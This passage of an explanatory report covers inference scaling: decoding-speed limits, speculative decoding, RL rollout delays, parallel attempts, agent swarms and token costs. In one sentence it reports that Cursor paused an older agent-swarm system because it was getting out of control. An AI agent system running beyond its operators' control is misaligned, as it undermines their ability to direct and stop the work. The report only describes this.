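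These results are good evidence that what a model keeps in its context matters, but not that it needs a larger window. In OpenAI's experiment, both versions worked within a limit of about 175,000 tokens.

The apparent benefit of longer thinking also depended on the harness. Raising the effort from low to max added 45 points with the Standard harness but less than one with the Provider Adapter, partly because scores there were already close to 100%. Some of the apparent gain on the Standard harness may therefore have come from the model redoing reasoning it had already done and lost.

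## How decoding speed limits thinking

Even a model with an unlimited context window would need time to fill it. Models generate a chain of thought one token at a time, a process called decoding, and can't start a token until the previous one is finished. A developer with twice as many chips can serve twice as many chains, but can't have half the chips generate the first half of a chain while the rest generate the second half. Extra chips speed up a single chain only by sharing the work on each token, and that helps only up to a point.

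### The minimum time per token

To produce a token, the chips have to read from memory all the parameters the model uses for it, along with the KV cache. When several chips share the work, they also have to exchange results at every layer before the next layer can start. If they can't read and communicate at the same time,

time per token ≥ bytes read / total memory bandwidth + communication time,

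where memory bandwidth is the number of bytes the chips can read per second. Suppose each token requires reading 100 GB and the chips together read 64 TB per second. Reading takes about 1.6 milliseconds. If communication takes another 1 millisecond, the model can write at most about 390 tokens per second. Doubling the number of chips halves the reading time and raises the limit to about 560. No number of chips can raise it past 1,000, because the millisecond of communication remains.

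In practice, communication takes longer as the number of chips grows. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, estimates by how much for a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. Each layer has four matrix multiplications that must happen in order, and after each one the chips have to add up their partial results. With N chips, about √N of them take part in each addition, which needs about 2(√N − 1) hops between chips at roughly a microsecond each. So

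time per token = layers × 4 × 2 µs × (√N − 1) + bytes read / (N × bandwidth per chip).

Llama 3 70B has 80 layers and takes up 140 GB at 16 bits per parameter. On H100 chips, which each read 3.3 TB per second, the formula gives:

| Chips | Reading | Communication | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21.2 ms | 0.3 ms | 47 |
| 8 | 5.3 ms | 1.2 ms | 154 |
| 26 | 1.6 ms | 2.6 ms | 235 |
| 100 | 0.4 ms | 5.8 ms | 162 |

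The fastest setup has 26 chips, and adding more makes the model slower. The last row underestimates the speed, because engineers would link that many chips in a way that needs fewer hops. The formula is fairly accurate for such a simple one. In 2024, the fastest provider using Nvidia chips served this model at about 150 tokens per second.

With the best number of chips, decoding speed grows only with the cube root of memory bandwidth, so eight times the bandwidth would double the speed. The time per token grows roughly with the square root of a dense model's size. Google's PaLM models fit this rule closely, with best times of 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token at 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. A more detailed version of Erdil's model suggests that three generations of Nvidia chips, from the V100 to the H100, raised the maximum speed of Llama 3 70B only from 105 to 152 tokens per second.

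### Paying for speed

Providers rarely run a model at its maximum speed, because it is much cheaper to process many users' chains in one batch, where each read of the parameters serves every chain. At 16 bits per parameter, an H100 can handle about 300 short chains before the arithmetic takes longer than the reading. But the chips also have to exchange data for each chain, so a large batch spends more time on communication. Fast service needs smaller batches and more chips, and both raise the cost per token.

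For Llama 3.1 405B, Erdil estimates that a sensible setup runs 58 chains on 8 chips, giving each user 61 tokens per second at $1.31 per million tokens. The maximum speed is 122 tokens per second, with 48 chips working on a single chain. At his rental price of $2 per chip-hour, this costs about $219 per million tokens. A provider could add a few users with little loss of speed, so nearly doubling the speed would cost well below $219 per million tokens. The trade-off is still far worse than it would be without communication delays, when a provider could quadruple the speed for each doubling of cost per token.

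Long chains make the trade-off worse because each chain has its own cache to read. For Mistral Large 2, generating each new token in a chain with 100,000 tokens of context requires reading a 36 GB cache. It also requires reading 244 GB of parameters, but one read serves every chain in the batch. With more than about seven such chains in a batch, the caches take longer to read than the parameters. Reading the caches costs about $6 per million tokens at any batch size.

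Providers now sell speed separately. Anthropic's *Fast mode* page advertises up to 2.5 times the usual output speed from the same model. The company charged up to six times the standard price for fast mode on Claude Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*. For Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, TecAdmin reports that a million output tokens cost $80 in fast mode, double the normal price of $40, and $20 in batch mode for customers who can wait.

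Erdil found that providers' speeds and prices in 2024 made sense if customers valued a token roughly in proportion to the cube of its speed. Such customers would pay up to eight times as much per token for twice the speed, and about 16 times as much for 2.5 times the speed, so even the original fast mode would have been a bargain for them. But Erdil used the cube because it made his model match the market for open models, and it may not describe people who leave an agent running overnight.

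### How long people wait in 2026

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Artificial Analysis measured it at 54 tokens per second on its highest effort setting. A later reading was 71, and the firm's November figures appear to range from 45 to 49 across the five effort settings. Fifty tokens per second is therefore a reasonable round number for a frontier model at normal speed.

The newsletter post *The Sol Also Rises* puts OpenAI's Codex coding service at about 100 tokens per second in its fast mode and Claude Opus 4.8 at about 150. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) describes a mode that runs GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens per second on Cerebras chips, but only for selected customers.

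Smaller models can be faster still. MEO Advisors' *Median output throughput (tokens/s)* (2026) lists Gemini 3.5 Flash at 222 tokens per second and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b at 358. Techzine's *OpenAI swaps Nvidia for Cerebras with GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark* reports that GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a smaller OpenAI coding model, exceeds 1,000 on Cerebras hardware.

At these speeds, a single chain of thought takes this long to write:

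| Length of chain | 50 tokens per second | 750 tokens per second | 1,000 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens | 3.3 minutes | 13 seconds | 10 seconds |
| 100,000 tokens | 33 minutes | 2.2 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| 1 million tokens | 5.6 hours | 22 minutes | 17 minutes |
| 10 million tokens | 2.3 days | 3.7 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 100 million tokens | 23 days | 37 hours | 28 hours |

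If a benchmark score rises by the same amount with each tenfold increase in tokens, each of those gains also makes the wait ten times longer. GPT-6 Astra's results show the later part of such a curve. On Artificial Analysis's set of tasks, it scores 43 at low effort (averaging 3.1 minutes per task), 55 at high (8.0 minutes) and 57 at max (19.2 minutes). Going from high to max effort adds two points and about 11 minutes per task. The delay before the answer begins also rises, from 3 seconds at low effort to 37 at high and 200 at max.

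A model can finish tasks faster without faster decoding if it needs fewer tokens or steps. In OpenAI's simulations of computer-use tasks from OSWorld 2.0, GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task and scored 72.6%, while GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75 minutes and scored 65.7%.

### Guessing several tokens ahead

Speculative decoding partly avoids the limit of generating one token at a time. A small draft model quickly guesses the next few tokens, and the main model checks them in one pass. This is faster because the chips read the main model's parameters once for several tokens instead of once for each.

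The check preserves the quality of the output. If the draft model gave a token probability q and the main model gives it probability p, the software accepts the token with probability min(1, p/q). At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement for the rejected token from a corrected distribution. Any given text is then exactly as likely as if the main model had written it alone.

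If the main model accepts each guess with probability a, Erdil gives the average number of tokens gained from a draft of length γ as

(1 − a^γ) / (1 − a).

At an acceptance rate of 80%, each pass of the main model yields at most 5 tokens on average, however long the draft is. Drafting also takes time. If each draft token takes a tenth as long as a pass of the main model, drafts of 3 tokens make decoding about 1.9 times as fast, drafts of 7 about 2.3 times, and drafts of 20 only about 1.6 times. Erdil measured acceptance rates of 70% to 90% within the Llama family. At 80%, his full model predicts that Llama 3.1 405B would speed up from 35 to 71 tokens per second at a slightly higher cost per token.

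The gains shrink when a provider serves many users at once. *Scaling LLM Speculative Decoding* (2025) explains that the method uses arithmetic capacity left idle while the chips read from memory, and large batches leave less of it idle. *Speculative Decoding: Performance or Illusion?* (2026) found that the speed-up for Llama 3.1 8B on school maths problems fell from 1.73 times with one chain to 1.21 times with 128.

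Better drafting can still speed up decoding a lot. In *Speculative Speculative Decoding* (2026), extra chips prepare the next draft while the main model is still checking the last one. This made decoding almost five times as fast as ordinary decoding and about 30% faster than the best earlier speculative methods, with the largest gains in small batches. Other models may not see the same gains, because *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that the speed-up depends on the model, the drafting method, the batch size, the randomness of sampling, and the lengths of the context and the output. *Speculative Decoding Speed-of-Light* (2025) proves that there is an upper limit on the speed-up from any deterministic speculative method.

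### Reading fewer parameters

A mixture-of-experts model divides much of its network into parts called experts and uses only a few of them for each token, so the chips do less arithmetic and read fewer parameters. In Erdil's model, DeepSeek-V3 can reach 215 tokens per second, against 122 for the dense Llama 3.1 405B, although DeepSeek-V3 has more parameters in total.

In a large batch, the saving in arithmetic remains, but the saving in memory reads mostly disappears because different chains use different experts. If each token uses one expert in 32, chosen at random, the chips read about 3% of the experts for one chain, 27% for ten chains and 96% for a hundred. The chips also still have to communicate at each layer, even when each token uses fewer parameters, so a model with many layers stays slow. Some designs halve the number of exchanges per layer by running two parts of the layer at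 the same time. Erdil's formula implies that this would make a large model up to 1.6 times as fast.

### Keeping the model on the chip

Cerebras and Groq make chips that keep the model's parameters in on-chip memory, which is much faster to read than the separate memory beside a GPU. Erdil puts the bandwidth of Groq's chips at up to 80 TB per second, about 24 times that of an H100. Yet Groq served models only two to three times as fast as the best Nvidia-based provider. The cube-root rule predicts a factor of 2.9, so the small speedup is decent evidence that communication was limiting Groq's speed.

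Space on each chip is also limited. A Groq chip holds about 230 MB, so Llama 3 70B at 16 bits would need more than 600 of them. A Cerebras chip, which is the size of an entire silicon wafer, holds 44 GB, according to the company's *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (2026). Cerebras spreads a model's layers over several wafers and passes each token from one to the next. Long chains take up space too, and the 328 GB cache in the earlier million-token example would fill more than seven wafers on its own.

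OpenAI says Ultrafast is up to 14 times as fast as its Standard service. It is about 5 to 7.5 times as fast as the fast tiers of Codex and Opus 4.8. The comparison with fast tiers is a fairer measure of the hardware because standard services give up speed to lower cost.

Users also see less than the full speedup from faster decoding. On GDP-Val, a benchmark of professional tasks, Cerebras found that Ultrafast finished 5.6 times as fast as the standard version. If decoding was 14 times as fast in that test, decoding must have taken up about 88% of the original time. The other 12% would include running tools and reading documents, which faster decoding doesn't affect, so even instant decoding would have made the tasks only about 8.7 times as fast. Cerebras ran these tests itself, and results will vary with how much time an agent spends waiting for other software.

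### Why RL training has to wait

Decoding speed also limits how fast RL for reasoning can run, because the developer can't complete the usual kind of update until all of the step's sampled answers, called rollouts, have finished. At 50 tokens per second, a rollout can reach 180,000 tokens in an hour, not far above the 128,000-token limit that Microsoft AI reached. If every step took an hour, 10,000 steps, about the number in R1-Zero's training, would take 417 days. With chains of a million tokens, the same number of steps would take more than six years.

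The slowest rollouts affect training speed much more than typical ones. *DORA* (2026) reports that the longest 1% of answers were more than ten times as long as the median in both a public benchmark and a company's training. R1-Zero used 512 answers per step. If each answer has a 1% chance of being that long, more than 99% of steps will contain at least one. Most of the chips then sit idle while a few finish. In *Seer* (2025), this last phase took up to nearly half of the total rollout time.

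*Part II: ROLL Flash* (2025) found that extra chips barely shorten the end of a rollout, when only a few chains are still running. The reason is the same one that prevents extra chips from continuing to speed up a single chain. *BatchGen* (2026) spreads the last few answers over the idle chips and lowers the numerical precision, but this reduces rollout time by only 5% to 10%. *Seer* instead uses speculative decoding, which suits this phase because so few chains are running.

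Developers can also avoid waiting for the slowest answers. *DARTS* (2026) describes two ways. One is to start more problems than the training step needs, move on once enough have finished, and run the rest together later. The other is to pause unfinished answers and let the updated model continue them in the next step.

Asynchronous RL goes further by having some chips write answers continuously while others update the model with whichever answers are finished. This keeps the chips busy, but the model learns from answers that an older version of itself wrote, which can make training less stable. *ROLL Flash* therefore caps how many updates the model can receive between starting an answer and training on it. According to *Laminar* (2025), a cap of one update is too low to hide the delay from the longest answers. *Seer* notes that many practitioners still prefer to wait for every answer before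 updating the model, because training is then more reliable.

The cap also limits how much time asynchronous RL can save. If the longest answers take an hour and the cap is four updates, the developer can make at most four updates an hour without throwing those answers away. The 10,000 steps would then take at least 104 days instead of 417. Training would still take ten times as long if the answers were ten times as long.

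Developers can also take fewer training steps with more answers in each, since the answers within a step can run in parallel. Khatri and colleagues' larger batch reached a higher ceiling but needed more compute to get there. Developers who want models to think for days therefore have good reason to look for training methods that use short chains, such as Reasoning Cache.

### Which work can wait

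Some answers are useless if they arrive late. OpenAI suggests Ultrafast for diagnosing a system failure while it is happening, checking financial transactions, talking to customers and answering shoppers' questions. If a caller will wait ten seconds, a model can generate 500 tokens at 50 tokens per second, or 7,500 at 750. For such uses, faster decoding is as good as a larger token budget. If accuracy rises 15 points with each tenfold increase in tokens, generating 15 times as many in the same ten seconds adds about 18 points.

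Other work can wait for hours or days. According to The Decoder, Anthropic recommends its standard speed for long autonomous runs and bulk processing. Infobae's *Anthropic lanzó Claude Fable 5.2, una IA más rápida* (2026) relays two of the company's examples. In one, the model spent 30 hours turning the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. In the other, it designed an operating system over eight days. A single chain at 50 tokens per second would produce about 5.4 million tokens in 30 hours and 35 million in eight days, but more than 1,000 subagents worked on the operating system.

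Delays matter more when each result determines what to try next. OpenAI says its researchers often start a batch of experiments in the evening and read the results in the morning, and that Ultrafast lets them run several rounds in a working day. Twenty rounds would take 20 days with overnight runs, but five days at four rounds a day.

A very long chain may also finish after a better model has come out. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, 75 days later. A chain of 100 million tokens at 50 tokens per second would have taken almost a third of that time.

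## Running many attempts in parallel and combining them

A model has to write a single chain of thought in order, but it can write a hundred separate chains at the same time. At 50 tokens per second, an attempt of 20,000 tokens takes about 7 minutes. A hundred attempts would take 11 hours one after another, but about 7 minutes in parallel on enough chips. If each attempt has a 1% chance of being right, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%.

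Parallel attempts take as long as the slowest one, as with rollouts in RL training. If a program can check the answers, the system can stop all the attempts as soon as one passes. Otherwise, it can combine the finished attempts without waiting for the rest, but this risks losing the ones that needed the most reasoning.

Because of attention, short chains also need less compute for the same total number of tokens. In the earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter model, one chain of a million tokens takes 948 times as much compute as one chain of 10,000. A hundred chains of 10,000 tokens contain the same number of tokens but take only 100 times as much compute as one. Comparing methods at equal total tokens therefore understates the compute that very long chains need.

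### How coverage grows

*Large Language Monkeys*, the study by Brown and colleagues that Ord compared with o1, tested repeated sampling on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the software faults with one attempt at each. With 250 attempts at each, it fixed 56% at least once. The best single-attempt result from any system at the time was 43%.

That is a large gain, but much less than the pass@k formula gives if every fault is equally hard. At a 15.9% chance per attempt, 25 attempts would have been enough to fix nearly all of them. Brown and colleagues found that coverage over four orders of magnitude of attempts often fits

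−ln(coverage) = A k^(−b),

where k is the number of attempts and A and b are constants. When coverage is close to 100%, the left-hand side is nearly equal to the share of problems still unsolved, so that share falls as a power law. A curve of this form through the two SWE-bench Lite results has b ≈ 0.21:

| Attempts | Coverage if all faults were equally hard | Coverage on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
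| 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 25 | 98.7% | 39% |
| 250 | almost 100% | 56% |
| 2,500 | almost 100% | 70% |

(The 39% and 70% come from the curve and are not measurements.)

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) traces the slow growth to differences between problems. On any one problem, the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially with the number of attempts. But a benchmark can have a long tail of very hard problems whose success rates approach zero. After k attempts, most of the unsolved problems have a success rate below about 1/k. If the share of problems with a success rate below x is proportional to x^b, the unsolved share is proportional to k^(−b). If b is 0.2, making ten times as many attempts solves only 37% of the remaining problems.

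So the power law reflects the mix of problems at least as much as the way the model reasons. On a benchmark where the model has at least a 1% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, coverage would approach 100% within several hundred attempts. If the model could never solve some problems, coverage would level off below 100%. A good fit up to 1,000 attempts doesn't rule out either outcome at 100,000.

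In *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, Levi (2024) gets similar curves from a statistical model based on memorisation and finds that they match the behaviour of a simple generative model. This is some evidence that their shape doesn't depend on anything specific to large language models.

### Choosing an answer

SWE-bench Lite includes tests that show which attempt worked, but a programmer fixing a new bug may not have such tests.

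The simplest way to choose is majority voting, which takes the most common answer. Suppose a problem has one tempting wrong answer, and every attempt gives either that or the right one:

| Attempts | Vote is right, if 60% of attempts are | Vote is right, if 40% of attempts are | At least one attempt is right, if 40% are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% | 92% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% | almost 100% |
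| 101 | 98% | 2% | almost 100% |

With enough attempts, voting gets a problem right whenever the right answer is the most common one, and wrong otherwise. The right answer can win with only 20% of attempts if the wrong answers are scattered over dozens of different numbers. Voting suits the AIME, where every answer is a whole number, but it can't choose between essays, because no two will match.

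OpenAI's announcement of o1 reports that the model scored 74% on the 2024 AIME with a single attempt, 83% with a vote among 64 attempts, and 93% when a learned scorer chose from 1,000 attempts. This is a gain of 5 or 6 points per tenfold increase in tokens, close to the 5.3 points per tenfold between the two o3 preview runs. Longer thinking gave o1 about 30 points per tenfold increase, though at lower scores, where gains are easier. But OpenAI ran most of its o1 tests at the setting with the most thinking, so making more attempts may have been the only way left to use more tokens.

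A learned scorer is a second model that predicts whether an answer is right. Suppose 1% of attempts are right, and the scorer gives its top mark to 90% of right answers and 0.5% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, about 9 right answers and 5 wrong ones get the top mark, so a random pick among them is right about 64% of the time. With 10,000 attempts, the counts rise to about 90 and 50, so the pick is no more likely to be right. On a harder problem, where only 0.1% of attempts are right, the pick is right about 15% of the time. To be reliable on the hardest problems, the scorer has to give wrong answers its top mark less often than the model finds right answers.

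Brown and colleagues found that, with 10,000 attempts per problem, a model solved more than 95% of maths problems at least once. But using voting or learned scorers to choose among the answers stopped improving results after several hundred attempts.

Executable checks avoid most of this problem. A proof checker almost never accepts a wrong proof, so nearly every gain in coverage raises the score. Tests are less reliable, because a program can pass them all and still be wrong. Access to the checker can also be limited. At the informatics olympiad, OpenAI's specialised o1 did much worse with the permitted 50 submissions per problem than with 10,000.

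A model can also read several attempts and write a new answer. Andrew Ng's letter *Agents Running in Parallel Get There Faster* describes a simple version by Junlin Wang, called mixture-of-agents, in which several language models answer and another combines their answers. The combining model can choose a minority answer that is better argued, or use one attempt to fix a gap in another, so it can be right even when every attempt was wrong, which voting cannot do. A developer could train this step with RL by showing the model several of its own attempts and rewarding it when the combined answer is correct.

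However, merging many attempts can again exceed the context limit. A hundred attempts of 20,000 tokens each come to two million tokens, about twice the context window of most frontier models. The combining model would have to work from final answers or summaries, which may leave out the step where an attempt went wrong. It also can't start until the attempts finish, so the user waits for two rounds of thinking instead of one.

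### Parallel thinking in products

Google's Gemini Deep Think, OpenAI's Pro modes, xAI's Grok 4 Heavy and the "contemplating" mode of Meta's Muse Spark all explore several lines of reasoning on the same question in parallel. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* says that Grok 4 Heavy and GPT-5 Pro are more capable and reliable than single instances of the same models.

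Epoch AI attributes many of these improvements to the extra tokens. The multi-agent setup in Claude Research, for example, uses 3.75 times as many tokens as a single agent and 15 times as many as an ordinary chat. If a single agent gains 20 points from each tenfold increase in tokens, it would gain about 11 points from using 3.75 times as many. Only gains beyond that could be attributed to how the multi-agent system is organised.

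A single agent may not be able to use that many tokens, though, because they must all fit in one context. If ten sub-agents each read 500,000 tokens and send back a 2,000-token summary, the agent in charge reads 20,000 tokens instead of five million. Epoch AI adds that separate contexts help even when everything would fit in one, because similar pieces of code scattered through a long context can confuse a model.

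Moonshot trained its Kimi K2.5 model to divide up the work itself. Doubleword's *The swarm that designs itself* describes a trainable orchestrator that starts specialised sub-agents. Moonshot claims in its February 2026 technical report that this method cuts latency by a factor of up to 4.5 compared with a single agent. Doubleword's own framework builds on this design and gives each sub-agent a bounded task, from which it returns only its conclusions.

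Amdahl's law, a standard formula in parallel computing, gives an idea of what this figure means. If a share s of the work can't be divided, n agents finish

1 / (s + (1 − s) / n)

times as fast as one agent, and never more than 1/s times as fast. A 4.5-fold speed-up is therefore possible only if no more than 22% of the single agent's time went on indivisible work. Since 4.5 is the best case, most tasks presumably divide less well.

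Good organisation can matter as much as the number of agents. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had agents rebuild the database program SQLite. Its *Agent swarm model economics* describes a new system in which planner agents split the goal into smaller and smaller pieces and worker agents carry them out. With Grok 4.5, the new system reached 80% in four hours. Cursor had to pause its older system before the second hour because it was getting out of control. This is a company's account of its own product, but it shows how badly a group of agents can do without a workable division of labour.

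Training also affects how well models work together. Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent systems at OpenAI, says the company now sometimes trains models alongside other agents and gives them tools for sending messages. According to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*, he said this was hard because earlier reasoning models had learned to think alone, and messages from other agents disrupted their work.

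### What a swarm gains from more agents

A swarm is a group of agents that work on a task at the same time and can exchange messages. In autumn 2026, Ord analysed swarms as another form of inference scaling. According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 475*, Ord found that a swarm of four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total to match the performance of a single agent. Each agent in the swarm used about half as many tokens as the single agent, so the swarm could in theory finish in about half the time.

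Ord uses a model from economics of how much faster larger teams finish a job. In this model, n agents make progress n^λ times as fast as one, where λ is what economists call the "stepping on toes" parameter. If λ is 1, the agents never get in each other's way, and if λ is 0, extra agents add no speed. Ord puts λ between 0.5 and 0.7 for swarms of GPT-5.6 Sol, about the same as for human teams.

The swarm then needs 1/n^λ of the time but uses n^(1−λ) times as many tokens:

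| Agents | Speed-up at λ = 0.5 | Total tokens at λ = 0.5 | Speed-up at λ = 0.7 | Total tokens at λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 times | 2 times | 2.6 times | 1.5 times |
| 10 | 3.2 times | 3.2 times | 5 times | 2 times |
| 100 | 10 times | 10 times | 25 times | 4 times |
| 10,000 | 100 times | 100 times | 631 times | 16 times |

The same formula implies that ten agents sharing a fixed token budget score as well as one agent with 32% to 50% of that budget. If scores rise 20 points with each tenfold increase in tokens, splitting the budget among ten agents lowers the score by 6 to 10 points compared with giving it all to one agent.

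The Reasoning Cache results also suggest that longer thinking works better than more attempts at equal token counts, at least for a small model. Sixteen long attempts solved a fifth of the problems that 256 short attempts had failed to solve.

The main benefit of using large groups of agents seems to be speed. Understanding AI reports that in tests from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, most of the gain came from increasing the number of agents from one to 10. With a two-hour limit, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller groups caught up when they had more time.

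The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that extra agents help much more with solving problems faster than with solving harder problems, where the gains are logarithmic or worse. Logarithmic gains are compatible with Ord's power law. If a score rises with the logarithm of effective tokens, and n agents are worth n^λ times the tokens of one, the score also rises with the logarithm of n. In the 20-point example, ten times as many agents would add 10 to 14 points. The returns would be worse than logarithmic if λ fell as the number of agents grew, or if the single agent's score had already begun to level off.

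Researchers from Microsoft and the University of California, Berkeley, found a possible exception in September 2026. Understanding AI reports that their teams of agents scored higher on some benchmarks than single agents that had plenty of time and resources, and finished one task that the single agent never completed. The teams helped most on long tasks where agents could check their progress along the way. λ has no clear meaning on a task that a single agent can never complete, because no number of extra tokens would let it match the team. The evidence comes from only a few tasks.

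OpenAI's announced solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, shows how much time parallel agents could save. Naam reports that about 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours. With Ord's range for λ, a single agent would have needed between one and six years. This is only a rough guide, because the range was estimated for GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI used a stronger model and probably a much larger swarm. Noam Brown wouldn't give the multi-agent approach even 10% of the credit for the result, and stressed how powerful the underlying model was. Even if he is right, the time saved matters, because few people would wait years for an answer when the next model might find it sooner.

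### Work that has to happen in order

Adding 1,000 numbers takes 999 additions, but enough helpers can finish in ten rounds by adding the numbers in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on. Other computations can't be divided at all. If a number has to be scrambled by a fixed rule a million times, starting each time from the previous result, a million helpers are no faster than one unless someone finds a shortcut in the rule. Computer scientists call the number of steps that must be done one after another the depth of a computation.

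A language model does a fixed amount of sequential work for each token, however hard the question is. A model with 80 layers passes each token through all 80 in order. Writing a chain of thought adds sequential work, because each new token depends on the ones before it. A chain of 10,000 tokens can involve 800,000 layers of computation in sequence. A hundred separate chains of 100 tokens use the same number of tokens, but none involves more than 8,000 layers in sequence.

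In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal worked out what this extra depth makes possible. An idealised model that answers at once can solve only problems that split into parts it can work on at the same time, such as adding a list of numbers. If its chain of thought can grow as some fixed power of the problem's size, it can solve any problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows in the same way. These results describe what a model could do with the best possible parameters, but they don't guarantee that training will find them. For example, Laber and colleagues' models became less accurate on long sums.

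*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) argues that many important problems are inherently serial, so developers can't solve them by adding parallel compute alone. The argument depends on the widely believed but unproven assumption that some problems an ordinary computer can solve in a reasonable number of steps have no fast parallel solution. It also applies only to the general case of a problem, and typical examples may be easier to divide. For especially hard problems, the exponential amount of computation needed for the search may become the bottleneck before the number of sequential steps does.

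Theory alone can't settle how much real work is serial. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* proposes testing practical tasks with different mixes of serial and parallel compute, and acknowledges that this evidence is still lacking.

*Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) represents a task as a network of steps, where an agent can begin a step only when the steps it depends on are finished, and simulates a single agent and a swarm working through it. The longest chain of dependent steps sets the minimum time. If a project has 100 steps of an hour each, and the longest chain has 20, no swarm can finish in less than 20 hours, and on average there is only enough work for five agents.

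Chai scores each run by the share of steps finished and by the value of the most valuable step finished. A large swarm can raise the share considerably by finishing many easy steps near the start, but the extra agents do little to help reach the most valuable result if it lies at the end of a long chain. Searching for software bugs mostly suits a swarm because, as Anthropic's Frontier Red Team points out, an agent that misses a bug doesn't directly undermine another agent's work. The team found coordination much harder when agents relied on one another, as they do in large software projects.

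Work that looks serial can often be divided if someone can guess the intermediate results. One mathematician can assume a lemma and use it to prove a theorem while another tries to prove the lemma. Two programmers can agree on how their parts will connect and write them at the same time. Speculative decoding relies on the same idea. The scrambled number is an extreme case because nobody can guess its value halfway through. In most projects people can make a reasonable guess, but they have to redo some work when the guess is wrong. That repeated work is one plausible reason λ is below 1.

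Physical delays remain even when the thinking can be divided perfectly among agents. If an experiment takes a week and its result determines the next one, more agents can analyse the result faster or run other experiments at the same time, but they can't make the experiment finish sooner. Noam Brown doesn't expect swarms of agents to speed up AI research a hundredfold any time soon, though he doesn't rule out a factor of three.

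### Buying speed with tokens

Parallel work can be a fairly cheap way to save time. Ord estimates that finishing a task 2.5 times as fast takes about four to six agents and 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Anthropic's fast mode is up to 2.5 times as fast and doubles the price of each token on Claude Fable 5.2, so the two cost about the same. A user could combine them, because fast mode speeds up each chain while parallel agents divide the task. Fast mode also works on tasks that can't be divided.

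Larger speed-ups require more tokens. Finishing ten times as fast takes about 27 agents and 2.7 times the tokens if λ is 0.7, or 100 agents and ten times the tokens if λ is 0.5. Independent attempts can be even more expensive, because the user pays for the failed attempts as well as the successful one.

If each of the 10,000 agents in the Navier–Stokes run wrote 50 tokens per second without pausing, they would have produced about 160 billion tokens in 88 hours. Noam Brown said that 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well. OpenAI hadn't tested this, because running thousands of agents again just for a comparison was too expensive.

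## What each answer costs and how fast that cost falls

Users pay for every token a model writes, whether it comes from one long chain or from thousands of agents. Providers set one price for the text a model reads (input) and a higher one for the text it writes (output), so

cost = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price.

Output totals already include thinking tokens, as *WorkFactory* (2026) notes when explaining its cost formula, so adding them separately would count them twice.

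### A query at three lengths

*Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) collected list prices on 6 October 2026 for the models it tested. A million output tokens cost between $0.40 and $50. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol charges $10, according to *PCF All The Way Down* (2026). *Commodifying thinking* puts Claude Fable at $50, ten times the price of Anthropic's smaller Haiku 4.5, though the newer Claude Fable 5.2 costs $40. (Faster service costs extra.)

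| Tokens written | At $0.40 per million | GPT-6 Sol, $10 per million | At $50 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $0.0004 | $0.01 | $0.05 |
| 10,000 | $0.004 | $0.10 | $0.50 |
| 100,000 | $0.04 | $1 | $5 |

A 2,000-token question adds less than half a cent at GPT-6 Sol's input price of $2 per million tokens, so almost all of a long answer's cost comes from thinking. An answer of 100,000 tokens costs about a dollar, which is a small price for one good answer. A company that answers a million such questions a day would pay about $1 million daily, compared with about $14,000 if each answer took 1,000 tokens.

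Agents also spend a lot on reading, because they reread the whole conversation at every step. GPT-6 Sol costs $0.20 per million tokens to read text already in its cache and $2.50 per million to add new text. Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and code, and at each step writes 1,000 tokens and gets 1,000 back from its tools. After 50 steps it has written 50,000 tokens and read nearly 3 million, for a total of $1.34. After 100 steps the total is $3.66, so doubling the number of steps multiplies the cost by 2.7.

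*Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) gives a similar breakdown for coding agents at Kimi K3's list prices. Output made up 3.6% of the tokens and 54% of the cost at low thinking effort, and 2.5% of the tokens and 50% of the cost at maximum effort. Multiplying an agent's total tokens by the output price would therefore overstate its bill many times over.

The choice of model affects cost even more. In *Same Context, Different Agents*, a data-analysis task cost $8.46 with GPT-6 Astra, more than 150 times as much as with the cheapest model, which cost at most $0.055.

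### Ord's hourly cost

Time horizons have grown exponentially, but METR's headline figures don't include the cost of running the models. Ord examined that cost in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025). He notes that since GPT-2, models have grown about 4,000-fold in parameters, and the number of tokens they generate per task has grown about 100,000-fold.

He measures hourly cost, which is the cost of running a model on a task at its 50% time horizon, divided by the number of hours the task takes a human. If a model has a two-hour horizon and running it on a two-hour task costs $20, its hourly cost is $10, however long the model takes.

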